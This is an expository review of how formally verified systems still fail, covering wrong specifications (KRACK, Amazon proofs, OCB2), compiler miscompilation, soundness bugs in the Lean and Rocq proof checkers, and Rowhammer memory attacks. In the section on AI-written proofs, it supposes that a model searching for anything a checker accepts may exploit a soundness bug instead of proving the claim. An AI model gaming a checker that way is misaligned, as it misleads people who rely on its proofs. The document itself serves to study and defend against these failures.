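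If the fourth message gets lost, the router sends the third one again. The phone then installs the same key a second time and sets the packet number back to zero, so a new packet *m*₂ may use the same keystream *k* as an earlier packet *m*₁. Anyone listening receives *m*₁ ⊕ *k* and *m*₂ ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ gives 1 for bits that differ and 0 for bits that match. Combining the two removes the keystream:

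(*m*₁ ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*m*₂ ⊕ *k*) = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂.

A listener who knows one packet can therefore work out the other. Radio noise can cause such a repetition, and an attacker within range can cause it deliberately. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published the flaw in October 2017 as KRACK, short for "key reinstallation attack". Most of the phones and computers they tested were vulnerable. Android 6 was among the worst affected, because it could replace the real key with one of all zeros.

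A 2005 analysis by He, Sundararajan, Datta, Derek and Mitchell proved that the handshake produces a secret key and confirms the identity of both parties. KRACK contradicts neither result, since the attacker does not learn the negotiated key and cannot impersonate anyone during the handshake. Other researchers had proved the encryption secure as long as packet numbers never repeat. Vanhoef (2017) stressed in the conference talk *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that nobody had proved the combination secure. The cryptographer Matthew Green made the same point in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) and compared the omission to testing two components separately but never together.

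Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, identify three simplifications in the 2005 analysis, any one of which was enough to hide KRACK:

- It did not model the encryption that uses the key.
- It modelled only one of the protocol's counters, and took for granted that this counter always rises. In devices that follow the standard, it may not.
- It treated the handshake as a fixed sequence of steps, leaving out many of the transitions that the standard allows.

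The assumption about the counter was false, so a missing requirement was not the only problem.

Manufacturers could repair WPA2 with a software update, and updated devices still worked with old ones. This fits Willison's argument that engineers can correct a conventional flaw and restore full protection, but the repair took more than one attempt. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed a countermeasure, and the IEEE, the engineering body that publishes the standard, adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found ways to bypass both countermeasures.

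Cremers and colleagues then spent about 12 person-months on a much more detailed model. In it, any repeated packet number reveals the key to the attacker, which is worse than what happens in reality. They proved that two rules Vanhoef and Piessens had proposed, one in 2017 and one in 2018, are together enough to keep the keys secret and the handshake authentic. The rules are that a device must not reset the packet number of a key it is already using, and must delete the key for group messages before entering a power-saving mode.

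The proof leaves open whether an attacker can make a device reinstall a group key, which might let old broadcast messages pass as new. The model also excludes mistakes in particular products, such as Kr00k, a flaw that made some Wi-Fi chips keep transmitting data after a device had disconnected.

### Rechecking Amazon's proofs

Academics studying somebody else's protocol wrote the 2005 proof, whereas Amazon's engineers write and maintain proofs about their own code, including aws-c-common, a C library of basic data structures. Each "unit proof" resembles an ordinary test of a single function, except that a tool searches all inputs up to some size for one that breaks the specification. The engineers write the specification in C too, so any programmer on the team can read it.

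In *Verifying Verified Code*, Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021) spent a year moving these proofs to other tools, transferring all 169 to one and 153 to another. They found six errors in the specifications, at least three of them at least two years old. They also found a library function that breaks a rule of C, though they do not know whether this causes failures in practice.

One of the six errors made a check vacuous. In simplified form, the check ran only if

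*a* < *b* − 5 and *a* ≥ *b* + 5.

The programmer had written "and" instead of "or", so if *b* is 20, *a* would have to be both below 15 and at least 25. Amazon's coverage report, which lists the lines that a proof reaches, showed that this check never ran, but people seem to have missed it. Such reports are hard to interpret because a line can be unreachable for good reasons, so there is no clear standard for passing.

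Another error was in the specification for a function that multiplies two 64-bit numbers and reports when the result is too large. The specification tested whether *adding* the numbers would give too large a result. The product of 2³³ and 2³³ is 2⁶⁶, which does not fit in 64 bits, but their sum is only 2³⁴, so a correct function would have failed the check on this input. To save computing time, the proof allowed only zero and the largest 64-bit number as the first factor. The wrong test happens to give acceptable answers for those two values, so nobody noticed the error.

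Amazon corrected the test, but Priya and colleagues argue that the correction created a different problem. The new specification uses the verification tool's built-in test for multiplication overflow. When the tool analyses the library, it replaces the library's multiplication function with that same test, so the proof compares the test with itself and does not check any code that customers run.

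Assumptions about memory hid other mistakes. Priya and colleagues at first modelled every request for memory as succeeding. When they allowed requests to fail, they found that their definition of a valid buffer was too weak. A buffer with no data and no memory could count as valid even if it claimed room for 100 bytes. Ordinary tests had missed this because every correct buffer also meets the weaker definition. After Priya and colleagues reported the problem, Amazon reviewed all its proofs of this type and fixed many other problems.

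### When the operating system is the attacker

Most programs trust the operating system. Some Intel processors let a program run in an "enclave", a region of memory that even the operating system cannot read or change. Researchers had verified parts of this design, including properties that keep an enclave's data confidential. But a program in an enclave still has to ask the operating system to open files, and *BesFS* (Shinde, Hobor and colleagues, 2018) points out that the operating system may give false answers.

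A program that records votes in an encrypted log may create a new, empty log if the operating system falsely claims that none exists. Encryption does not prevent this, since the operating system never needs to read the votes. Shinde and colleagues examined how four enclave systems open files and found weaknesses in all four, though none had claimed a guaranteed defence. Similarly, a proof that uses a processor model without a clock does not cover attackers who measure time.

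Shinde and colleagues wrote a specification that lets the operating system return any answer and requires the program to stop safely if the answer is wrong. They proved their design correct with a proof assistant but then translated it into C by hand, so the theorem does not cover the C code that runs. The theorem also covers only files, although an operating system can return wrong answers about other things, such as memory and the time.

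### Errors inside the proofs

OCB2, a method of encrypting messages and detecting tampering, failed because of a mistake in the mathematics. Its designer published it in 2004 with a security proof, and it became part of an international standard in 2009. The proof relied on a component called XEX*, which is secure only when used within certain restrictions. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) showed that OCB2 sometimes violates those restrictions, so the theorem about OCB2 was false even though the theorem about XEX* was true.

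Inoue and Minematsu (2018) found the flaw while rereading the proof for educational purposes. They believed OCB2 was secure and first tried to fix what looked like a tiny flaw, but they ended up able to forge messages. About two weeks after they published this, another researcher showed that OCB2 did not keep messages fully confidential either, and three days later someone else announced a way to recover complete messages. In January 2019 the standards committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), announced a "major weakness", and ISO/IEC (2020) left OCB2 out of the next edition. The attacks do not work on OCB1 or OCB3, the versions before and after it.

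Machine checking should catch an error of this kind, since a proof assistant accepts the use of a theorem about a component only where the theorem's conditions hold. But Dupressoir, Hülsing and colleagues report in *How Hard Can It Be to Formalize a Proof?* (2025) that writing machine-checkable proofs in cryptography is still prohibitively complex in many cases. Many of the proofs behind widely used encryption therefore depend on human readers to check them.

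A machine-checked proof can also give false confidence. A zero-knowledge protocol lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. For example, someone might prove that they are over 18 without giving their date of birth. *Boosting the Performance of High-Assurance Cryptography* (Dittmer, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2023) presented a formally verified implementation of one such protocol, written in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography, and compiled into a working program. Its developers claimed three guarantees: an honest prover always succeeds, a false statement does not pass, and the verifier learns nothing about the secret.

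Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl (2025), in *Who Verifies the Verifiers?*, showed that the second and third guarantees failed. A dishonest prover could get a false statement accepted, and a verifier could recover the secret. They attribute the first failure to an incorrect soundness proof within a flawed EasyCrypt model. The second came from an inadequate definition of zero knowledge that the project had inherited, so other projects that use it may have the same weakness. They also found a gap in the handwritten proof on which the EasyCrypt proof was based, although its importance depends on how one interprets the protocol. Pereira also co-wrote the 2023 paper.

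These errors were more serious than the ones in libcrux, where the running code was correct and did not match the faulty specification. Here the developers generated the program from the flawed model, so there was no independently written version to compare it with. Testing only the unverified code around the program would not have found these errors, although most of the known faults in other verified systems were in such code.

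### Counts without a general rate

Nobody has surveyed specifications in general, so the share that are wrong is unknown. The Amazon study comes closest to giving a rate because Priya and colleagues worked through a complete set of proofs. They found six errors in 169 unit proofs, or about 3.6 per hundred. But only three of the six were in individual proofs, and the others were in shared definitions or stand-in code that could weaken several proofs at once. The figure is also a minimum, since Priya and colleagues do not know what errors remain and give no total for the problems Amazon found in its own review.

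The other cases are too few and too unusual to give a failure rate. Two of three guarantees failed in the zero-knowledge implementation, but that is one program. WPA2 and OCB2 are well known because somebody broke them. The specification errors in HACL* and libcrux were found in other ways, so adding them would not make the sample more representative.

The gap in the WPA2 analysis went unnoticed for 12 years and the mistake in OCB2 for 14. An average of such figures would be misleading, because it would include only errors that somebody found.

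The harm varies even more. The vacuous check at Amazon hid no known fault in the library, while the gap in the Wi-Fi proof hid a flaw in most of the devices that Vanhoef and Piessens tested. So even a reliable error rate for specifications would be a poor guide to the risk.

### Ways to find a wrong specification

Different methods exposed the six errors in Amazon's specifications.

| Error | What exposed it |
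|---|---|
| The definition of a valid buffer checked its length instead of its capacity | A vacuity warning, then letting memory requests fail |
| A comparison treated an empty string and an empty buffer as different | Letting memory requests fail |
| A multiplication check tested for overflow in addition | Removing a restriction on the inputs |
| "And" in place of "or" made a check unreachable | Vacuity detection |
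| A proof assumed the validity rule for the wrong kind of string | A compiler warning |
| A stand-in for a deletion function did not reduce the count of entries | Using the real function instead |

Vacuity detection searches for checks that can never run. It doesn't require knowing what the program is for, so it is easy to apply widely, but it cannot detect a missing requirement. It also raises false alarms, partly because compilers duplicate some code and delete code they classify as useless.

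Engineers can test a specification by trying it on a system they know is broken. When Cremers and colleagues removed the fixes from their model of WPA2, the KRACK attacks reappeared, which is good evidence that the model includes the relevant behaviour. Under the 2005 model, the broken protocol would have passed. The method works best for known attacks, though a model detailed enough to reproduce one may also reveal unknown ones.

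Independent reviewers found the most serious errors. Vanhoef noticed the Wi-Fi flaw while checking a claim for another paper, when he wondered what would happen if the line of code that installed the key ran twice. Such discoveries depend on people being able to get and understand the specification. Green complains that the IEEE writes its standards in private meetings and that researchers had to wait six months after publication for free copies. The WPA2 standard was also more than 3,000 pages long and had no formal description of the handshake's states.

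Reviewers have an easier job when developers write down every assumption. The Ethereum Foundation has published a review of the assumptions behind proofs about SP1, a system for showing that a program ran correctly. One is that a memory-protection feature is switched off. If it is switched on, the rules no longer force the system to check each instruction against the program it is supposed to be running. Operators can look up whether the feature is on.

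The developers also assumed a mathematical statement about memory checks because they could not get their tool to prove it. No one can tell from a setting whether that statement is true. If it is false, even a bug-free checker may accept proofs of other false statements.

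## Bugs in compilers and proof checkers

Even when the specification is right, a guarantee proved about source code depends on the proof checker and the compiler working correctly. Researchers have found serious bugs in both kinds of tool, including some tools that their makers had verified.

### Miscompilation and random testing

Some compiler bugs are obvious because the compiler crashes. Others cause a miscompilation, in which the compiler silently produces machine code that does the wrong thing. Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, give a precise definition. Let P(*x*) be the set of results that the source program may produce from input *x* under the rules of the language, and T(*x*) the set that the compiled program may produce. The compilation is correct for *x* if

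T(*x*) ⊆ P(*x*).

P(*x*) can contain several results because a language may leave some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which to evaluate a function's arguments.

Compilers can miscompile even very simple programs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a function that sets *x* to 1 and *y* to 255 and returns whether *x* is greater than *y*. The GCC compiler that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 compiled it to return "true". Ubuntu's developers had modified GCC heavily, and the original version did not have this bug.

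Yang and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs, a method called differential testing. If two compilers agree and a third differs, the third is probably wrong, so nobody has to work out the right answer in advance. The method works only if each test program has a single correct output, which is hard to ensure in C. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, after which a program may do anything, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose among several permitted results.

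Differential testing would miss a mistake that every compiler made. But Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a test program.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to reports of more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams. Two widely used compilers, LLVM and GCC, accounted for 202 and 79 of them. GCC's developers gave 25 of their bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release until the bug is fixed. Each of the five commercial compilers crashed, and also miscompiled programs, within a few hours of testing. Programmers who distrust a compiler often turn its optimisations off, but 11 of the miscompilation bugs in GCC and LLVM appeared even then.

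Yang and colleagues also compiled a million random programs with successive versions of both compilers. LLVM 2.4 miscompiled about 7.5 per cent of them, and LLVM 2.8 only about two in a million. LLVM's developers had been fixing the bugs that Csmith exposed, so these figures probably overstate the compiler's overall improvement. Csmith could not generate floating-point arithmetic at the time, so neither figure covers bugs in it.

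### What the proof of CompCert covers

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof. The proof shows that if CompCert compiles a program, and the program never does anything undefined, the resulting assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source.

Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert. They found six miscompilation bugs in the unproved front end, which reads the source code. One made a comparison treat −1 as larger than a number that is always 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler, a separate program that converts the instructions to binary, rejected the oversized numbers, so users got an error message instead of a faulty program.

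"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reported bugs in the optimisation stages of every compiler tested except CompCert, whose optimisation stages are proved correct. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover some tricky number conversions in the front end.

Later work did find bugs in the verified parts of CompCert. *Guarantees in Software Security* (Böhme, 2024) describes two that Kang and colleagues discovered. One was in an analysis of the values variables can take, and it went undetected because the specification missed a case that arises when programmers compile a program from several source files. The other was in a helper function whose proof relied on a false axiom. As with the Wi-Fi and Amazon proofs, the checker worked correctly, but people had given it flawed input.

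*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines everything else that users of CompCert and two of its variants must trust. CompCert's developers wrote most of the compiler in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. A tool translates that code into the programming language OCaml, and the rest is written directly in OCaml.

| Trusted component | What Monniaux and Boulmé report |
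|---|---|
| Rocq's proof checker | About one critical bug a year, but very unlikely to affect CompCert by accident |
| Translation from Rocq to OCaml | No known bug that makes CompCert miscompile a program |
| Reading and interpreting C | Minor departures from the standard, one of which could make an array three bytes long instead of four |
| Expanding compound instructions | An operation for copying memory silently produced wrong code on four types of processor |
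| Printing the assembly code | Some rarely used multiply-and-add instructions came out with their arguments in the wrong order |
| Assembler and linker | Outside the proof, though the assembler has caught some of CompCert's mistakes |

They also found mistakes that had not yet done any damage. A processor keeps the values it is working on in registers, and CompCert's specification lists which registers each compound instruction may overwrite. Several of these lists were incomplete, which apparently caused no miscompilations because CompCert never kept anything important in the missing registers. But a developer could have written an optimisation that did, proved it correct and released a compiler that generated faulty code.

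CompCert's record is therefore much better than that of ordinary compilers, but many people cannot use it. Monniaux and Six (2021), in *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination*, explain that it optimises code less thoroughly than GCC or LLVM. Developers adapted the seL4 kernel for CompCert and found the result too slow. Monniaux and Boulmé quote another reason from Gernot Heiser, who leads seL4's design. CompCert's proof and seL4's use different logics, and nobody can be certain that they interpret C the same way. Heiser considers it safer to compile seL4 with GCC and then check the machine code against the source.

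### How often miscompilations affect real programs

Hundreds of compiler bugs found with random test programs do not necessarily lead to hundreds of faulty programs, because the test programs look very different from what people write. When researchers present work on compiler testing, audiences often ask whether the bugs matter.

Marcozzi and colleagues tried to answer this for LLVM's C and C++ compiler. They took 27 miscompilation bugs that random testing had found and LLVM's developers had since fixed. For each bug, they compiled 309 software packages with the compiler from just before the fix and again with the compiler from just after it. Where the two compiled versions of a package differed, they ran the package's own tests on both. The packages contained more than 10 million lines of code, and the experiments took about five months of computer time.

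| Outcome | Package builds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The package compiled successfully | 8,284 | 100% |
| The compiler reached the code that the fix changed | 5,804 | 70% |
| The conditions for the bug may have been present | 2,283 | 28% |
| The bug and its fix led to different machine code | 477 | 6% |
| A test gave a different result | 1 | 0.01% |

Twelve of the 27 bugs changed at least one package, but usually only a tiny part of it. The single failed test was in zsh, a program for typing commands. One more test failed in an additional experiment on SQLite, a database with unusually thorough tests, but there the compiler had miscompiled the test code instead of the database.

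Bugs that users ran into apparently did no more harm than bugs from random programs. When Marcozzi and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten user-reported bugs, the bugs changed only 2 per cent of builds and caused one test failure. Each bug had damaged at least one real program, but that apparently doesn't mean it will damage others.

These results support the premise that people reasonably accept the risk that remains in conventional systems, at least for accidental failures. They are weaker evidence about attacks. About 13 per cent of the test runs could not start, and tests that do run try only some of a program's possible inputs. Marcozzi and colleagues also inspected a sample of the altered machine code by hand and found that any change that could affect the program typically did so only in very specific circumstances at run time. Such circumstances seldom arise by chance, but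 an attacker who controls the input may be able to create them. The study did not measure effects on security.

### Correct optimisations that remove a protection

A compiler can weaken a program's security without miscompiling it. Suppose a program compares each guess with a secret 16-byte code and stops at the first wrong byte. An attacker who can measure the response time precisely can work out the code one byte at a time, with at most 256 × 16 = 4,096 guesses instead of up to 256¹⁶. Cryptographers prevent this by writing constant-time code, whose running time does not depend on any secret. In this example, the program would always compare all 16 bytes.

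However, an optimising compiler may make the program skip the remaining comparisons after the first wrong byte, since they can't change the result. The program still accepts the right code and rejects every other, so T(*x*) ⊆ P(*x*) holds for every input, and the compilation counts as correct because the definition covers results but not running time.

Memory can leak secrets in a similar way. A programmer may overwrite a password with zeros once the program no longer needs it. If nothing reads the zeros afterwards, the compiler may delete the overwriting as useless, and the password stays in memory. Böhme reports that D'Silva and colleagues identified several standard optimisations with such effects. Compiler writers can prove that these optimisations preserve a program's meaning, but the proofs don't cover the state of the machine that runs it, so the optimisations can still leave secrets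 behind, remove security checks or make running time depend on secret data.

A verified compiler solves this problem only if its specification also covers timing and leftover data. Ordinary tests do not detect it because they compare outputs, and the outputs are correct. The experiment on 309 packages would therefore have missed it even if Marcozzi and colleagues had included optimisations of this kind. Developers who need constant-time code have to examine the machine code again whenever they change the compiler or its settings, since a new version may optimise the same source differently.

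### Soundness bugs in proof checkers

A soundness bug in a proof checker undermines more than one theorem, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. If somebody can get the checker to accept a proof of "false", they can also get it to accept a proof that a program full of bugs is secure.

A small kernel limits this danger, but Monniaux and Boulmé note that developers have added fast calculation methods to Rocq's kernel, and that these methods have had several critical bugs. One bug allowed a proof of "false" using a data type with more than 255 variants.

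People have found about one soundness bug a year in Rocq and about one a decade in Isabelle, the proof assistant that seL4's developers use. Lean's designers aimed for a simpler kernel than Rocq's, and nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the version before the current one.

In March 2026, an AI model with hints from an expert produced seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq in about 72 hours. If each proof used a different bug, the bugs were found at about 850 times the historical rate. The same effort produced no proofs of falsehood in the official Lean 4 kernel.

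Lean's clean result did not last, because Patrick Hulin discovered a soundness bug with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean (2026) released a fix on 22 July. The bug gave attackers little that was new, since they could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already get a bad proof accepted in cruder ways. The bug also did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be fraudulent.

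### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The next bug did affect comparator. It came to light through the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in which you start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, and multiply it by 3 and add 1 if it is odd. The conjecture is that repeating this always leads to 1. For example, starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof written with the help of AI. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour, according to excerpts from their account in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

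Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. The mathematical theory behind Lean was not at fault. The component that processes ordinary source code would have caught the error, but Kumar's proof bypassed that component by sending the definition directly to the kernel.

Two separately written checkers, the Lean 4 kernel and nanoda, accepted the same false proof. In the public security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) took this to mean that rechecking a proof with an independent tool had not been sufficient to protect against the flaw. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), nanoda did not have the kernel's bug but had an unrelated one, which somebody else had reported and Bailey had only just fixed. The false proof exploited both bugs and passed a week-old version of nanoda.

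skybrian's excerpts add that Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggests that both discoveries came when they did because AI models had become good enough to make them.

This episode is weaker evidence against double-checking than it first appears, because an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. But a second checker helps less if part of it is copied from the first. The handling of these definitions in lean4lean, another checker, was based on Lean's own code and had the same bug.

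### More bugs in August and September

Lean's developers kept looking for similar faults. On 10 August, Lean (2026) listed fixes for three more soundness bugs and a possible fourth. One of the three could also make comparator accept a false proof, unless the user ran an external checker such as nanoda as well.

On 14 September Lean (2026) announced fixes for three more ways to prove "false", all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had used the company's internal AI models. Nanoda also accepted one of the false proofs, and apparently shared the kernel's fault, since this time the release notes mention no separate bug in nanoda. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean would have rejected that proof. In July, lean4lean had shared the kernel's fault and nanoda had not.

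Another of Selsam's proofs exploited Lean's runtime instead of the kernel's logic. Lean counts how many parts of a program are using each object in memory. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make this count overflow and corrupt the object. This overflow threatened the checking of proofs, unlike the one that fuzzing had exposed in the same runtime a few months earlier, which affected programs written in Lean. Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime were safe from this attack.

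Compiled code can also let an invalid proof through even when the kernel works correctly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short, invalid proof of a theorem that Andrew Wiles took years to prove. It uses a Lean option to trust the result of running compiled code, and Lean's compiled function for cutting up text did not match its mathematical definition. The fault was present in every stable version up to 4.33.1. A proof that uses this option depends on the compiler as well as the kernel, so a compiler bug can allow false statements to be proved.

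### Why the discovery rate rose

Lean's developers fixed eight confirmed soundness bugs between 22 July and 14 September, although no one had ever reported one in the kernel of Lean 3. Some of the increase may reflect new code, since Lean 4 is a different program. But AI-assisted searching is a more plausible explanation for so many discoveries within eight weeks. According to Lean's release notes, it found at least four of the bugs.

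Suppose a checker contains 20 soundness bugs, and a year of normal use has a 5 per cent chance of exposing each one. People will then find about one bug in the first year. If AI models make the search a hundred times as intensive, the chance of finding any particular bug within a year rises to

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4 per cent,

and nearly all 20 will probably turn up. The checker was just as unsound the year before, and it is safer once its developers have fixed the bugs.

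Historical rates are therefore a poor way to rank proof assistants. Isabelle may have had fewer reported bugs than Rocq because its kernel is simpler, or because fewer people tried to break it. The absence of bugs found in Lean in March was also weak evidence, since it came from one search lasting a few days. A more informative test would give the same AI model the same time and equally good expert hints for each checker, and would be repeated after the developers fixed the bugs it found.

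Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, wrote in a comment that Brossard quotes that such discoveries are "going to keep happening" because AI models are very good at exploiting soundness bugs.

### Whether soundness bugs do practical harm

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, says he knows of no practical harm from soundness bugs. But in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, written after the false Collatz disproof, he points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and that "a new and monstrous bug" could appear tomorrow.

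Paulson's reply is convincing when people write proofs honestly. A mistaken proof normally fails because some step does not follow. A soundness bug would let it through only if the proof contained the unusual construction that triggers the bug, exactly where the proof is wrong. Monniaux and Boulmé make a similar argument about CompCert. For a bug in Rocq to have let its developers prove an incorrect optimisation, they would have had to trigger the bug by accident, reviewers would have had to overlook it, and testing would have had to miss the faulty optimisation. Lean's developers say that the September bugs matter for proofs from untrusted sources, because all three required deliberately constructed input.

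The argument is weaker when the author of a proof wants the checker to accept an invalid proof. Brossard gives the example of a company that uses a proof as evidence for a security certificate. A supplier could add a malicious component to the project that makes the checker accept a false claim about the product. No case of this is known, but few suppliers would have had the skill to try before AI models could find soundness bugs quickly.

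AI-written proofs fall between these cases. The developer may not intend to deceive anyone, but a model that searches for anything the checker will accept may find a soundness bug before it finds a valid proof. This is most likely when the theorem is false, since no valid proof exists. If the proof is hundreds of thousands of lines long, people are also unlikely to notice the problem by reading it.

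Users can protect themselves by running proofs from untrusted sources through current versions of several checkers. They can also recheck old proofs after a bug in a checker is fixed, which Brossard recommends for proofs that support critical software. Any proof that depended on the bug should then fail, and the rest should still pass, except for a few that need adjusting to the new version.

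## Memory errors and Rowhammer

The guarantees described so far, including those of seL4 and CompCert, assume that memory keeps whatever a program last wrote to it. Sometimes a stored bit changes by chance, because of a stray particle or a manufacturing defect. An attacker can also change bits deliberately, by running a program that disturbs memory it has no permission to write to. Engineers have good statistics on the chance failures and protect well against most of them, but they have spent more than a decade trying to stop the deliberate ones.

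### Random faults in data centres

*DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder and Pinheiro, 2009) recorded memory errors in Google's servers over two and a half years. DRAM, the main memory of nearly all computers, comes on small circuit boards called modules. More than 8 per cent of the servers' modules had at least one error in a year.

Counts of faulty parts are more informative than counts of errors, because one defect can cause errors repeatedly. Over 214 days, 1,742 of the 32,768 nodes in a Blue Gene/L supercomputer logged about 227 million memory errors, an average of 130,000 each. The other 95 per cent of the nodes logged none. On another supercomputer, Jaguar, permanent faults made up at least 70 per cent of all memory faults, so most faults came from damaged hardware rather than particle strikes.

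Servers handle most of these errors with error-correcting code (ECC) memory. A common version stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, which is enough to correct one wrong bit and to detect two. Suppose each of the 72 bits has a chance *q* of one in a billion of flipping between two checks, independently of the others. Then

- the chance of one flip is about 72*q*, or 7 in 100 million;
- the chance of two flips is about (72 × 71 ÷ 2)*q*², or 3 in 10¹⁵.

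A single flip, which the code corrects, is about 28 million times as likely as a double flip. Real faults are not fully independent, because a failing chip can corrupt several bits together, so some large systems use stronger codes. But an accidental fault is no more likely to occur where the code is weak than anywhere else.

### Processors that compute wrong answers

ECC does not help if a processor computes the wrong value and the memory then stores it correctly. Engineers call this silent data corruption because the system neither crashes nor reports an error.

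Facebook, now Meta, began investigating silent data corruption in 2018. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes one processor that calculated 1.1⁵² correctly but gave the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. A program that used such calculations to work out file sizes treated some files as empty and skipped them, so data went missing. By 2021, Meta had found hundreds of faulty processors. Their errors were often repeatable, unlike those that radiation causes.

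Hochschild, Turner and colleagues found a few unreliable processor cores per several thousand machines at Google (*Cores that don't count*, 2021). *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) puts Meta's figure at about one machine in 1,000 and reports an expected rate of one silent corruption every one to two weeks in a large AI training run.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) argues that at least ten times as many defective chips pass manufacturers' tests as the industry aims for. In its measurements, the median faulty processor produced 820,000 incorrect outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. For faulty AI accelerators running training jobs, the figure was about one every 45 days.

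Suppose a company has 10,000 machines and one in 1,000 has a faulty processor. Together, the ten faulty processors would produce a wrong output about every five days. The company can plan for that rate. It can also look for the faulty processors and replace them, because the same ones fail repeatedly.

### How Rowhammer works

A DRAM cell stores a bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the computer refreshes every cell, typically every 64 milliseconds. The cells lie in rows, and the chip has to activate a whole row to read any cell in it. Each activation slightly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. If a program activates a row often enough before the next refresh, a nearby cell can lose so much charge that its bit flips.

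Operating systems keep programs apart by controlling which addresses each program can use. Rowhammer bypasses this control because the attacking program accesses only its own addresses but corrupts data in adjacent rows of memory. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) therefore presented the effect as a failure of memory isolation, the property that accessing one address has no side effects on data at another. Unlike attacks on speculative execution, which mostly read secrets, Rowhammer changes data.

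The problem gets worse as manufacturers fit more cells into the same space, because smaller cells are easier to disturb. By 2020, researchers had found a chip in which 9,600 activations were enough to flip a bit.

Rowhammer bit flips are only partly predictable. Mutlu and Kim, in *RowHammer*, say they occur at "consistently predictable bit locations". But *FP-Rowhammer* (2023), which found flips in all 36 identical modules it tested, reports that repeating the same test on the same rows did not always flip the same bits. The overall pattern was still distinctive enough to tell one module from another. The physics is not settled either. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) attempts to close the gap between experimental measurements and the predictions of cell models. It also covers RowPress, a related effect that depends on how long a row stays open.

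### Defences from DDR3 to DDR5

DDR3, DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of the standard for computer memory. *RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016) summarises Kim and colleagues' tests from the DDR3 period, in which 110 of 129 modules made between 2008 and 2014 had disturbance errors. The oldest of the 110 dated from 2010. Errors occurred in between 83 and 88 per cent of the modules from each of the three manufacturers, so the cause was not one company's poor workmanship. However, the tests used special equipment, and ordinary software might have flipped bits in fewer modules.

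In 2015 Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Google used software to flip bits in memory on 15 of 29 laptops, and Google's researchers used such bit flips to gain higher privileges on a test system. According to eWeek, the researchers suspected that manufacturers had seen Rowhammer as "only a reliability issue" and thought it too hard to exploit.

Manufacturers added target row refresh to DDR4, a circuit that looks for rows accessed suspiciously often and refreshes their neighbours early. According to Jattke's *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations*, vendors introduced it to prevent Rowhammer. They kept the design details secret, so customers could not check whether it did. In 2020, Pietro Frigo and colleagues' TRRespass attack flipped bits in 13 of 42 DDR4 modules (31 per cent).

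A year later some of the same researchers presented Blacksmith, a program that searches automatically for weaknesses in a module's defence. It found them in all 40 modules they tried. In an email that Slashdot quotes, two of the researchers estimated that known attacks could now affect 80 per cent of devices, and said the faults "cannot be patched due to their hardware nature".

The 31 per cent in 2020 depended on the strength of the attack as well as the weakness of the memory. It greatly understated the share of unsafe modules, and the higher figure a year later did not mean that DDR4 had become three times worse. Later tests can also give low figures, as in 2023, when Wei He and colleagues found flips in only 6 of 33 modules. The same year, *Retrospective* (2023), which looks back on the 2014 paper, reported that researchers could reverse-engineer and easily bypass the built-in defences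 of every chip they had tested. Two studies from 2020 had already led JEDEC, the industry's standards body, to reorganise its Rowhammer group, which then published two papers on defences.

DDR5 held up better at first. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that an attack called ZenHammer had flipped bits in one of ten DDR5 devices. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) found that DDR5 was harder to attack because its version of target row refresh had far fewer blind spots. Their own attack, announced in September 2025, got past this defense on all 15 modules they tested. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* calls it the first Rowhammer exploit to gain higher privileges on a standard desktop computer with DDR5.

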